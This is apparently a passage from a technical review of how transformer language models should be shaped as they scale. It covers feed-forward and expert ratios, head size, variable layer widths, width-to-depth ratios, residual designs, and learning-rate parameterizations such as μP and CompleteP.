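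Five blocks of width 614 have almost exactly the same parameter count as one of width 3,072, so this experiment varies the arrangement of a layer's feed-forward weights but not their number. The larger hourglass models, up to 8 billion parameters, also changed depth and width. At 906 million parameters, the width rose from 1,536 to 2,496 and the depth fell from 24 layers to 12. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, stayed within 1% of that of the conventional models at all three larger sizes. Deriving width from parameter count would give an error of more than 60% for such a model.

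### The same ratio in a mixture of experts

In an MoE layer, d_ff has no single meaning, because each token passes through several small feed-forward blocks. Suppose a router picks K experts for each token, one further shared expert processes every token, and all of them have inner width d_m. The counterpart of the feed-forward ratio is then

(K + 1)·d_m / d

With gated experts, the active feed-forward parameters in a layer come to 3·d² times this ratio, just as in a dense layer. A layer of width 2,048 with K = 8 and experts of inner width 768 has a ratio of 9 × 768 / 2,048, or about 3.4.

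Wan and colleagues tested this ratio with 30 models, as a side study to their joint method for choosing MoE shapes. At each of six compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, they fixed compute per token, active parameters and total parameters at the best values they had found, then trained models with ratios of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. According to curves fitted to the results, loss differed by less than 0.5% between ratios at every budget, and the lowest loss came at a ratio between 3.0 and 3.5.

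They conclude that engineers can choose the ratio to suit their hardware, which is reasonable between 3 and 5. But the best values are at the bottom of the range, so the experiment can't show whether 8/3, or a ratio closer to the low ones Bian and colleagues favour for dense models, would do better. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, half a percent of loss is also equivalent to about 7% more parameters. Two ways of extrapolating the curves beyond the tested budgets give different best ratios, though the differences in performance stay small.

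Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, argue against any fixed ratio of expert compute to attention compute in MoE models. They found that the best ratio rises as a power of training compute. For layers with 65 experts, 3 of them active, their formula gives a ratio of 0.72 at 10¹⁹ training operations and 1.29 at 10²¹, the compute used in their largest runs.

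Some of that rise would occur even if the feed-forward ratio stayed constant, because comparing queries with keys takes a smaller share of the compute in a wider model. At the study's context of 4,096 tokens, with ordinary attention and an active feed-forward ratio of 4, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the compute ratio from 1.0 to 1.5.

The study's choice of data points also favoured a rising curve. Where the measured optimal ratio fell as compute grew, Li and colleagues treated the drop as a fluctuation and used a second-best point instead if its loss was within 0.001 of the best. They explain in an appendix that a falling ratio would contradict what the industry expects. Because loss changes so little near the optimum, it gives little guidance on how to scale the ratio.

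### Head size and head count

Designers rarely change the size of an attention head when they make a model larger. The original transformer had 8 heads at width 512, which makes each head 64 long. A table in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) shows how little that has moved:

| Model | Width | Heads | Width per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | 512 | 8 | 64 |
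| BERT-Large (2019) | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| LLaMA-65B (2023) | 8,192 | 64 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 128 | 128 |

Width grew 32-fold while head size only doubled. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) notes that most families of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) likewise add heads and keep head size fixed. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) calls this practice standard in research on widening models.

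We might expect a middle head size to work best. Each head produces one pattern of attention over the earlier tokens, so a few large heads can follow only a few patterns at once, while very small heads are limited in the patterns they can form. In *SAS* (2025), models of width 768 had a perplexity of 6.08 with a single head and reached their best result, 5.82, with 12 heads of length 64. Perplexity then rose gradually as the count went up to 96. These results cover one model size, about 125 million parameters, with a context of only 512 tokens.

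*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, treats heads as statistical estimators. It derives a best head size that grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the number of heads grows almost in proportion to their combined size. This matches what designers do, although the derivation assumes that the heads can learn different enough things. Adding heads without shrinking them also lowers loss, but *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) finds diminishing returns.

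Head size drops out of the parameter count so long as the heads add up to the model's width, but they don't always. According to Bian and colleagues, most open-weight models, including Gemma and Qwen3, have attention matrices that are not square. Kaplan and colleagues' general count allows for this:

N = 2·d·L·(2·d_attn + d_ff)

Here d_attn is the combined length of the attention heads. If it is twice the model width d and the feed-forward ratio is 4, a layer has 16·d² parameters instead of 12·d², and the model width for a given N and L falls by 13%.

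Grouping the key and value heads instead increases the width, by 8% in the earlier example with 8 groups and 10.25·d² parameters per layer. Bian and colleagues found no consistent relation between the amount of grouping and loss, so they left grouping out of their scaling law and tried the few values that divide the number of heads.

### Should every layer have the same width?

Every formula so far gives one width for the whole model. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) let width vary between layers in *Variable-Width Transformers*. They compared five width profiles at 500 million parameters and got the lowest loss from a model that starts wide, narrows towards a bottleneck and widens again at the end.

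The vector passed between layers keeps its full length. A narrow layer reads and updates only the first part of it, and the rest skips unchanged to the next layer wide enough to use it. Wu and colleagues put the bottleneck three quarters of the way up the stack, made it 0.3 times as wide as their uniform-width baseline, and changed the width by a constant factor from layer to layer. Matching the baseline's parameter count then fixes the remaining widths. For a 40-layer baseline with a width of 1,600, the bottleneck is 480 wide and the outer layers are roughly 3,000 wide.

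Parameters grow with the square of width, so equal totals require

(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_L²) / L = d²

The average of unequal numbers is smaller than the square root of their average square. The variable model therefore has a smaller average width than the uniform one, so its key-value cache is smaller and comparing queries with keys takes less compute.

Wu and colleagues trained dense models of 200 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, and an MoE with 3 billion total parameters, about 1 billion of them active. The variable-width version had the lower loss in all five cases, by 0.6% to 1.2%. At 2 billion parameters, loss fell from 2.751 to 2.726 and the average width from 1,600 to 1,426.

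The paper's abstract reports a 22% reduction in training compute. This figure comes from curves fitted to the losses, which imply that a variable-width model could match the 2-billion-parameter uniform model with 77.8% of its compute. At equal parameter counts, the direct saving was between 2.5% and 3.7% for the dense models and 4.6% for the MoE. These savings are in operations, not hours. Running such models on real hardware would require new low-level code for many different layer sizes, and unequal layers are harder to divide among GPUs.

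It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the profile itself. All the dense uniform models had a width-to-depth ratio of 40, and Wu and colleagues did not search for a better uniform shape. The outer layers in their profile need a vector nearly twice as long as the uniform model's, and a longer vector may help by itself. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) separates the length of that vector from the width at which the layers compute. In 12-layer models of width 768, doubling the length lowered validation loss from 3.157 to 3.130 and added only 4% more parameters.

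*Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) kept the model's width constant and varied only how feed-forward capacity was distributed across layers. Concentrating it in 70% to 90% of the layers often beat spreading it evenly, and concentrating it in 10% to 30% did worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to larger feed-forward parts in the middle layers, where their own design is narrow. They suggest that varying a layer's full width is a different operation with a different best profile. This may be right, but no experiment has yet combined the two.

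The parameter formula still holds if d is the root-mean-square width. A derived width of 1,600 would give about the right size for the 2-billion-parameter model but would overestimate its key-value cache by 12%.

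## How much does the ratio of width to depth matter at a fixed size?

Even with the proportions inside each layer fixed, the 91-billion-parameter model could have 113 layers and a width-to-depth ratio of 72, or 28 layers and a ratio of 585. In experiments on text at a fixed size, changing this ratio tenfold or more has usually changed loss by a few percent.

### The 2020 result for text

The belief that shape hardly matters comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They trained models of different depths L and chose each width d to keep 12·L·d² roughly constant. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, although its ratio of width to depth was 715 instead of 33. The 6-layer model had about 10% fewer parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues corrected for such differences with their fitted law for model size. Across the whole experiment, varying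 the ratio by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

Their standard run made 250,000 updates of about 524,000 tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through their dataset. They estimated that a different random seed changes the final loss by about 0.02. A 3% difference in loss is about 0.07 at this model size, so the gap between the two shapes is probably real.

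As with the feed-forward ratio, reducing loss by 3% takes almost 50% more parameters. Width and depth can't account for all of the spread of more than 8% that Wan and colleagues noticed, because it covers every configuration tested. The experiment does establish that loss doesn't rise sharply in the middle of the range. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of width to depth, clearly departed from the common trend.

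Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the exact number of layers might matter little because a deep transformer may behave like a collection of shallower ones whose outputs add up. Other researchers had already suggested that image networks behave this way.

### A much deeper optimum for images and mathematics

The same research group soon found that the best ratio is much lower for some other kinds of data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel and to answer computer-generated mathematics problems. They compared ratios at each of a few model sizes, training the models close to convergence. For both kinds of data, loss was lowest at a ratio of about 5, at least ten times smaller than the best ratio for text, which they put at around 100.

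For the 91-billion-parameter model, a ratio of 100 means 91 layers of width 9,130. A ratio of 5 means 673 layers of width 3,360.

The image models also had thinner layers, with 3·d² parameters each instead of 12·d², because their feed-forward width equalled the model width and the combined width of their attention heads was only a quarter of it. An image model with a ratio of 5 therefore has the same depth and parameter count as a standard model with a ratio of 2.5, so adjusting for layer size widens the gap between image and language models. The mathematics models in this test had the same layer proportions as language models, so their ratios can be compared more directly.

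Mathematics probably calls for so many layers partly because these models had to answer straight away, with no written working, so every step of a calculation had to happen inside the stack. Theory gives some support to the idea that how much depth helps depends on the data. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed a simplified transformer that works out a linear rule from examples in its context. In their model, L layers carry out L steps of gradient descent, a method that improves a solution a little at a time.

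One layer does as well as many if the contexts are long and the inputs have the same statistics in every context, because training can store the right correction in the weights. If the statistics change between contexts, no stored correction fits them all, and extra layers keep reducing the error. The model uses a simplified form of attention and has no feed-forward parts, so it can't give a ratio for real systems. Bordelon and colleagues also write that existing theory cannot justify a fixed ratio of width to depth as compute-optimal.

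### Newer sweeps on text

Petty and colleagues traded layers against feed-forward width at three fixed model sizes, training every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text. The best depth was 5 layers at 41 million parameters, 12 at 134 million and 24 at 374 million. Single-layer models had perplexities 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times the best at those sizes, but adding the first few layers removed most of the difference.

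Perplexity rose slowly beyond the best depth. The rise began once the feed-forward width fell below the model's width, which forces the feed-forward part to compress each vector into a shorter one and lose information. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the deepest models did worse because they had too many layers or because the feed-forward part of each layer was too narrow.

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) varied width and depth directly, along with how the layers connect. In a standard transformer, each attention or feed-forward part computes a change to the vector it receives and adds that change to the vector. The path that computes the change is called a residual branch. In the usual arrangement, Pre-LN, the branch first rescales the vector to a standard size. *DepthBench* compared Pre-LN with nine alternatives, using seven shapes of about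 400 million parameters each. The shapes ranged from 16 layers of width 1,216 (a width-to-depth ratio of 76) to 70 layers of width 640 (a ratio of 9). Each model trained on 8 billion tokens.

Two of the alternatives behaved quite differently from the standard design. Hyper-connections keep several parallel copies of the vector and learn how to mix them. Full attention residuals let each layer read a learned mixture of all earlier outputs.

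| Residual design | Loss, 16 layers (ratio 76) | Loss, 32 layers (ratio 28) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.8% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −1.2% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −1.1% |

The change of 0.023 for the standard design is about as large as the seed-to-seed variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for their own models, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But loss rose at every step from 16 layers to 32, even though the 32-layer model had 9% more parameters in its layers. It had more because a narrower model uses less of a fixed total on embeddings. Head size slightly confounds the comparison, since every model had 16 attention heads and the dimension of each head therefore shrank with the width, from 76 to 56.

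With hyper-connections or full attention residuals, loss kept falling as depth increased to 70 layers. It also kept falling in a control experiment that fixed the parameters in the layers, rather than the total, at 300 million.

To look for the reason, Wang and colleagues swapped pairs of layers in trained 32-layer models. In the last three quarters of the standard model, only about 8% of swaps changed the loss by more than 15%, compared with about 46% in the model with full attention residuals. Many late layers in a standard transformer seem to make small, nearly interchangeable adjustments, which would explain why adding more of them helps so little.

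Not every new residual design brings these gains. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, two recent Chinese models, use related designs, but the less resource-intensive variants in the experiment didn't improve steadily with depth. Block attention residuals, which save only a few combined outputs for later layers to read, did best at 20 layers and were worse at 32. Until the first saved output is available, each layer mostly rereads the original embedding, which wasted the first eight layers of the 32-layer model. The constrained form of hyper-connections did best at 24 layers.

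The effect of depth can also vary with model size. At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still gained from depth, while ordinary hyper-connections no longer clearly did. But the larger models all used one learning rate, and Wang and colleagues suspect that hyper-connections needed finer tuning. *Depth Memory* (2026) repeats the sweep with another residual design. At 400 million parameters, this design did best at moderate ratios, but at 1.6 billion it improved steadily with depth. For the standard design, *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports that 64 layers did worse than 32 at about 7 billion parameters.

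### Depth and performance on tasks

All these comparisons use loss or perplexity, which average over every token. A deeper model might have the same average loss as a shallower one and still do better on problems that take several steps.

Petty and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on four tasks that require combining familiar words and structures in new ways, such as turning an English sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. Deeper models generally scored higher. They also had lower perplexity, which could have explained their scores, so the researchers compared deep and shallow models at training checkpoints where their perplexities were equal. The deeper models still generalized better, and they also did so when the researchers matched the models' loss on the fine-tuning task.

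Depth helps in a way that perplexity doesn't capture, but on three of the four tasks, accuracy levelled off somewhere between 2 and 6 layers. Most of the benefit came from the easier cases, in which a known word appears in a new position, and even deep models failed consistently on sentences with new structures. These results are a good reason to avoid very shallow models, but they don't help much in deciding whether a large model should have 50 layers or 100.

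Kaplan and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in ordinary text and found none. Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, depth made no difference to loss on books, Wikipedia and other sources beyond its effect on loss on the training distribution. The two results are compatible if depth helps with particular operations that are only a small part of ordinary text.

Some developers choose depth by comparing task scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, found that a 36-layer model outscored a 9-layer one with the same 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters. Their released model has 1.9 billion non-embedding parameters and 36 layers of width 2,048, a width-to-depth ratio of 57. They compared only two depths, which were far apart, so the result is stronger evidence against using 9 layers than for choosing 36.

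Results on harder tasks are mixed. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares deep and wide 3-billion-parameter models trained on 250 billion tokens. With standard connections, the deep model did worse than the wide one. With a design called KEEL, which rescales the vector after each addition instead of before, the deep model did better, especially on grade-school math problems and the MMLU exam questions. The ranking by training loss didn't match the ranking by task scores. Wang and colleagues, who included KEEL among their ten designs, found that depth didn't consistently improve its loss at 400 million parameters. The differences in model size and training length may explain why the results differ.

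Wang and colleagues also measured the probability their models assigned to correct solutions in coding, science and mathematics. Scores in science and mathematics improved consistently with depth for models with hyper-connections or full attention residuals, but the trend was weaker or irregular for the standard design. Current evidence therefore supports extra depth for reasoning tasks more strongly in models with altered residual connections than in ordinary ones.

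### Why a deep model can look worse than it is

In every sweep of this kind, the best learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update) and the best scale for the random initial weights may depend on width and depth. If researchers train all shapes with settings that suit one of them, the results will reflect both the quality of each shape and how well the settings suit it.

Deeper models can look worse than they are when the learning rate isn't tuned for them. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), deeper models did badly on an analogy task under the default settings but reached high accuracy after a search over learning rates.

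Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate for most of their runs with a formula that contains only the parameter count:

learning rate ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395·ln(N)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives a rule that sets the learning rate from the parameter count alone. At 1.5 billion parameters the rate is about 0.0003, whether the model has 6 layers, 48 or 207. The paper notes that the right rate might also depend on width, and that the scale of the initial weights might not have been properly tuned.

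Researchers can search for the best learning rate separately for each shape, as Wang and colleagues did at 400 million parameters. Or they can use a parameterization, a set of rules that adjusts the settings as width and depth change. With a good set of rules, they can tune a small model once and carry the result over to any shape.

### A rule for width

The standard rule for width is the maximal update parameterization (μP), which follows from how large a weight matrix's output becomes as the matrix grows.

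Each entry of the output is a sum of d products, one for each entry of the input. At the start of training the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √d. Making the variance of the initial weights proportional to 1/d keeps the output at a constant size. Training updates push the weights in directions that line up with the input, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the total grows as d. With AdamW, the usual optimizer, the learning rate for these matrices therefore has to fall as 1/d.

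Doubling the width thus halves the learning rate of the matrices inside the layers. The rule also divides the model's final output by the factor by which the width grows, and it leaves the learning rate of the embeddings unchanged.

### A rule for depth, and CompleteP

Adding layers raises a similar problem, because all the residual branches add their outputs to the same vector. The usual remedy is to multiply each branch by a power of 1/L:

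h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α)·F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ, F_ℓ is the residual branch, and α sets how quickly the branches shrink as the model gets deeper. Standard transformers have α = 0.

At the start of training, the outputs of the branches are random relative to each other, so the sum of L of them grows as √L. Multiplying each output by L^(−α) keeps the sum bounded only if α is at least 1/2. The effects of training updates add in the same direction across layers, so their sum is proportional to L·L^(−α). To keep that sum constant as depth grows, the learning rate has to scale as L^(α−1). A model four times as deep therefore needs half the learning rate if α = 1/2, and the same learning rate if α = 1.

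Earlier researchers disagreed about which of these two values works better. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1 by looking at what an update does inside a branch. Suppose the branch applies two weight matrices in a row. Training changes each by an amount proportional to L^(α−1), and this has two effects on the output:

- The changes to each matrix taken separately have an effect of size L^(−α)·L^(α−1), or 1/L.
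- The product of the two changes has an effect of size L^(−α)·L^(2(α−1)), or L^(α−2).

The ratio of the second effect to the first is L^(α−1), which is the same at any depth if α is 1. If α is 1/2, the ratio shrinks as 1/√L, so in a 100-layer model it is a tenth of its one-layer value. Each branch then behaves during training almost like a linear function of its weights, which is called lazy learning, and the model makes poor use of its depth. Only α = 1 avoids this in every layer, so Dey and colleagues combined it with the width rule and called the result CompleteP, for complete feature learning. CompleteP also adjusts AdamW's weight decay and a small constant in its update formula.

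They present the argument as an intuition, which assumes that the number of training tokens stays fixed while the model grows. Their experiments are better evidence. They trained models of width 256 with between 2 and 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initial scale changed with depth when α was 0 or 1/2, but not when α was 1. When they trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with better-chosen batch sizes and weight decay, the learning rate mattered much less, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses.

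Later work mostly supports scaling the branches by 1/L, though not always for the same reason. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) proves that with this scaling, certain measures of how sharply the loss can change do not grow with depth. In its GPT-2 tests, the same learning rate was best from 2 to 128 layers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) tested other optimizers at depths from 3 to 192 layers. The best learning rate for standard models shifted less with depth than with width, but 1/L scaling still gave lower loss.

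The clearest evidence against needing a depth rule is in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), where the best learning rate stayed about the same across the residual scalings and initializations tested. The need for a depth rule may therefore depend on the optimizer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) uses a variant of CompleteP and finds that the best settings still don't carry over automatically when the number of training tokens changes.

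### Which ratios remain efficient under CompleteP

Dey and colleagues then repeated the 2020 shape experiment using these rules. They trained 25 shapes at three sizes, with 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio of width to depth ran from about 4 to 960. They chose the learning rate once, on a model with 2 layers of width 256, and scaled it according to each parameterization.

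The rules assign quite different settings to different shapes. A model with 32 layers of width 1,984 is 7.75 times as wide and 16 times as deep as the base model, so CompleteP lowers the learning rate inside the layers from 0.0039 to 0.0005 and multiplies each residual branch by 1/16. For a model with 179 layers of width 832, the learning rate is 0.0012 and the multiplier is about 1/90.

These two shapes have nearly the same number of parameters, and each trained on 31 to 34 billion tokens:

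| Parameterization | Loss, 32 layers (ratio 62) | Loss, 179 layers (ratio 4.6) | Cost of the deeper shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth rule | 2.302 | 2.386 | 3.6% |
| α = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 | 3.9% |
| CompleteP (α = 1) | 2.286 | 2.330 | 1.9% |

About half of the apparent increase in loss from extra depth disappears when the settings follow the depth rule, so poor tuning explains only part of it. Average accuracy on six common-sense, knowledge and reading tasks also fell with depth, from 54.3% to 52.0% under μP and from 55.2% to 54.3% under CompleteP. On these tasks, extra depth brought no advantage that would make up for the higher loss.

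The deeper model still did worse after longer training. At 200 tokens per parameter, going from 24 to 125 layers in the 300-million-parameter model raised loss by 3.5% under μP and by 2.2% under CompleteP.

The most useful result for choosing a shape is the range of width-to-depth ratios that give near-optimal loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, models with a ratio as low as 11.8 stayed within 1% of the best loss under CompleteP, compared with 38.7 under μP. These limits correspond to about 97 layers under CompleteP and about 44 under μP. Wan and colleagues report that the near-optimal range for MoE models widens as compute grows.

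Even a model whose loss is within 1% of the minimum can use compute inefficiently. Dey and colleagues calculate that CompleteP saves 11.8% of the training compute at the best shape, where it lowers loss by 0.7%, and 34.4% at the deepest, where it lowers loss by 2.3%. At that rate, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about a sixth of the compute, so a designer needs another reason to choose a shape at the deep edge of the 1% band. The savings are relative to models whose learning rate came from a 2-layer model without a depth rule. A team that retuned the learning rate at 179 layers would probably recover part of the difference without CompleteP.

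The scaling rules μP and CompleteP gave the same best ratio of width to depth at each size: 32 at 50 million parameters, 43 at 300 million and 62 at 1.5 billion. However, this comparison can't detect differences smaller than the gaps between the ratios tested. At 1.5 billion parameters, the ratios tested on either side of 62 were 29 and 146.

### How the earlier sweeps hold up

Dey and colleagues argue that the 2020 experiment put deep models at a disadvantage. It probably did, but it may have hurt wide models too. Under the width rule, a model of width 4,288 should use only 37% of the learning rate that suits a width of 1,600, while a model of width 768 should use about twice that rate. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives all three nearly the same value. If that value suited the shapes in the middle, it would have raised the loss at both extremes, and the true curve would be flatter than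 the one they measured. Kaplan and colleagues' long runs should have limited the damage, since their larger models saw nearly 90 tokens per parameter and Dey and colleagues found that settings matter less in longer training. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the exact position of the optimum than on the finding that shape has a weak effect.

For images and mathematics, Henighan and colleagues found that deep, narrow models performed best, so any handicap from poor settings would have hidden part of their advantage. The confound therefore gives no reason to raise the ratio of 5, and the true optimum could be lower.

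Dey and colleagues make the same objection to the Gemstones models, whose learning rate was reduced with depth as 1/√L, which did not make deep models stable. The objection applies less to Wang and colleagues, who tried four learning rates for each shape at 400 million parameters. For the standard design, the same learning rate was best at every ratio, and shallower models still had lower loss. Their grid was coarse, with neighbouring rates differing by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and they used the same initial scale for all shapes. But the result agrees with the CompleteP experiment, in which properly scaled deep models came close to the best shape but did not beat it.

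Neither experiment combined the two remedies. Dey and colleagues tested only ordinary residual connections, and Wang and colleagues did not include CompleteP's 1/L scaling among their ten designs. For a standard language model of around a billion parameters, width-to-depth ratios between about 30 and 80 have the best support, and tripling the depth from there raises the loss by about 1% if the settings follow the depth rule. With full attention residuals, a much deeper model may be better.

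## Does the best ratio of width to depth stay constant as models grow?

The 91-billion-parameter model is 60 times larger than the largest model in the CompleteP experiment, so giving it a ratio between 30 and 80 assumes that the best ratio doesn't change with size. Whether it changes depends on how fast loss falls with width compared with how fast it falls with depth.

### The optimum for two power laws

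Suppose a model pays one penalty for being too narrow and another for being too shallow, and both shrink as power laws:

loss = E + A/d^a + B/L^b

E collects everything that shape doesn't affect, including the penalty for limited data. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and a and b set how quickly they shrink. (The letter a is an exponent from here on, and the ratio of width to depth is written d/L.)

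With N = 12·d²·L fixed, making the model 1% wider costs it 2% of its layers. The extra width lowers the first penalty by a% of its value, and the missing layers raise the second by 2b% of its value. At the best shape these changes cancel:

a·A/d^a = 2b·B/L^b

Depth therefore grows as d^(a/b). Write r for a/b. Since N grows as d²·L, it grows as d^(2+r), which gives

L ∝ N^(r/(2+r)) and d/L ∝ N^((1−r)/(2+r))

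If the exponents are equal, r is 1, depth grows as N^(1/3), and the best ratio of width to depth is the same at every model size. When both exponents are 1, that ratio is A/(2B). If loss falls more slowly with width than with depth, r is below 1, and width has to grow faster than depth.

The regression on the Chinchilla models' depths gives an exponent of 0.27, which corresponds to an r of about 0.74, a modest departure from equal exponents.

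### Why both exponents might be 1

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that both exponents are 1 in current language models. They attribute each exponent to a mechanism that should depend little on the details of the training data.

Width affects the loss through superposition. A language model has to represent far more features of text than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, and features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Two random directions in d dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/d on average, so doubling the width halves the interference. If the loss from interference is proportional to it, the part of the loss due to limited width falls as 1/d. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the features' frequencies be sufficiently balanced.

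The argument about depth comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), which considers three ways a model might use its layers. Each layer could build more abstract concepts from those in the layers below. The layers could be small steps along a smooth path, like the steps of a program that solves a differential equation. Or many layers could attempt much the same correction, each with different errors that partly average out.

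To tell these apart, the researchers measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector in Pythia, a family of open research models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers turned the vectors of 99.6% of tokens by similar small angles. The other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that layers build up abstractions one by one, because easy tokens should then finish early and hard ones late. In deeper Pythia models, the angle per middle layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive updates were also nearly uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path.

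Averaging leads to a depth exponent of 1 in three steps:

- Each of the L layers contributes an error of size about 1/L.
- Independent errors partly cancel, so L of them add up to about √L · 1/L, or 1/√L.
- Near its minimum, loss depends on the square of the error, so the penalty falls as 1/L.

On a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/L² once the model is well trained. The same sum gives a total error of L^(−3/2) and a penalty of 1/L³.

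Liu and colleagues tested both predictions by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the large network's layers had independent random weights, the fitted depth exponent stayed close to 1. When its layers all had the same weights, so that the large network followed a smooth path, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 during training.

These mechanisms lead to very different shapes. With a width exponent of 1 and a depth exponent of 3, r would be 1/3 and depth would grow only as N^(1/7). A thousandfold increase in parameters would then multiply the number of layers by 2.7 instead of 10.

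The evidence favors averaging, but a smooth path can also give a depth exponent near 1 if the network hasn't converged. This happened in the toy experiment when the targets were sharply peaked, and language models learn peaked distributions too. Liu and colleagues reply that a converged model on a smooth path would have an exponent of 3, though they acknowledge that they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms. The exponent for model size gives some independent support for averaging. If the width and depth exponents are both 1, loss at the best shape falls as N^(−1/3), close to the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. If the depth exponent were 3, the size exponent would be 0.43.

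Layers can also do different jobs even if averaging occurs. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers traced how the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" leads to "Seattle". An earlier group of layers gathered information about the Space Needle, and a later group picked out the city. A deeper model could have the same few groups with more layers in each, and the averaging would happen within each group.

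### What the Chinchilla data can and can't settle

Both teams fitted the formula to losses that other researchers had reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments. Liu and Gore set the width and depth exponents to 1 and the data exponent to 1/3, dropped the 10 points with the least training data, and fitted the remaining 235. They got A = 381 and B = 2.98, which puts the best ratio at about 64, with a standard error of 6. This is also the ratio that nanochat uses. At this ratio, a model with 91 billion parameters has a width penalty of 0.048 and a depth penalty of 0.024.

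A fit with both exponents set to 1 assumes a constant ratio, so it can't test for one. For that, the exponents have to be free, as they were in a second fit by Liu and Gore and in an earlier one by Liu and colleagues:

| Fit to Chinchilla data | Width exponent a | Depth exponent b | Exponent of L in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gore | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.29 |

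The main uncertainty is in the depth exponent. Moving it by one standard error in either direction gives values in the last column from 0.27 to 0.36 for the first fit and from 0.25 to 0.35 for the second. The data are therefore compatible with both a constant ratio and the slowly rising ratio from the regression.

The value of 64 isn't universal either. Fitted to the Pythia models, the same formula gives a best ratio of 37, with a standard error of 7. That would turn the 91-billion-parameter model's 123 layers into 177. But this fit estimates three numbers from six models, so it is thin evidence for a real difference. (A third family, Farseer, can't separate the two penalties at all, because its width grows in exact proportion to its depth.)

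According to Liu and Gore, ratios anywhere from 20 to 180 raise the loss by less than 5% of its reducible part, meaning the part above the floor that no model could avoid. Their formula gives a slightly narrower range. If x is the ratio divided by its best value, the combined width and depth penalty is multiplied by

(2/3)·x^(−1/3) + (1/3)·x^(2/3)

At width-to-depth ratios of 20 and 180, the combined penalty is 1.14 times its minimum. That penalty makes up half of the reducible loss at the compute-optimal point, so the reducible loss is about 7% higher than at the best ratio. The increase reaches 5% at ratios of about 24 and 157.

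Five percent of the reducible loss is a small part of the total loss, but making it up would take about 1.34 times as much compute, because reducible loss falls as the sixth root of compute in the same theory (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34).

The controlled experiments suggest that the true curve is flatter. The fitted formula predicts a loss difference of 0.19 between Dey and colleagues' two 1.5-billion-parameter shapes, which have ratios of 62 and 4.6. The measured difference was 0.044 with CompleteP and 0.084 without a depth rule. For Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer and 48-layer models, the formula predicts a difference of 0.29, but the measured difference was about 0.07. Differences in training data and tokenizers between these studies are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap in both cases. The Chinchilla models cluster near a ratio of 64, so they provide little evidence of how much an extreme shape raises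 the loss.

Liu and Gore expect new architectures to change A and B but not the exponents, and they suggest that attention residuals may change B in particular. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, full attention residuals lowered the loss and moved the best shape towards more layers. A change in B alone doesn't fit both results, because lowering B would make the best ratio, A/(2B), wider, and raising B would increase the loss. So either the width penalty, A, fell as well, or the design changed an exponent.

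### A depth limit set by width

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argue on theoretical grounds that a model's width limits how many layers it can use effectively. This contradicts the additive formula, which assumes that an extra layer helps a narrow model as much as a wide one.

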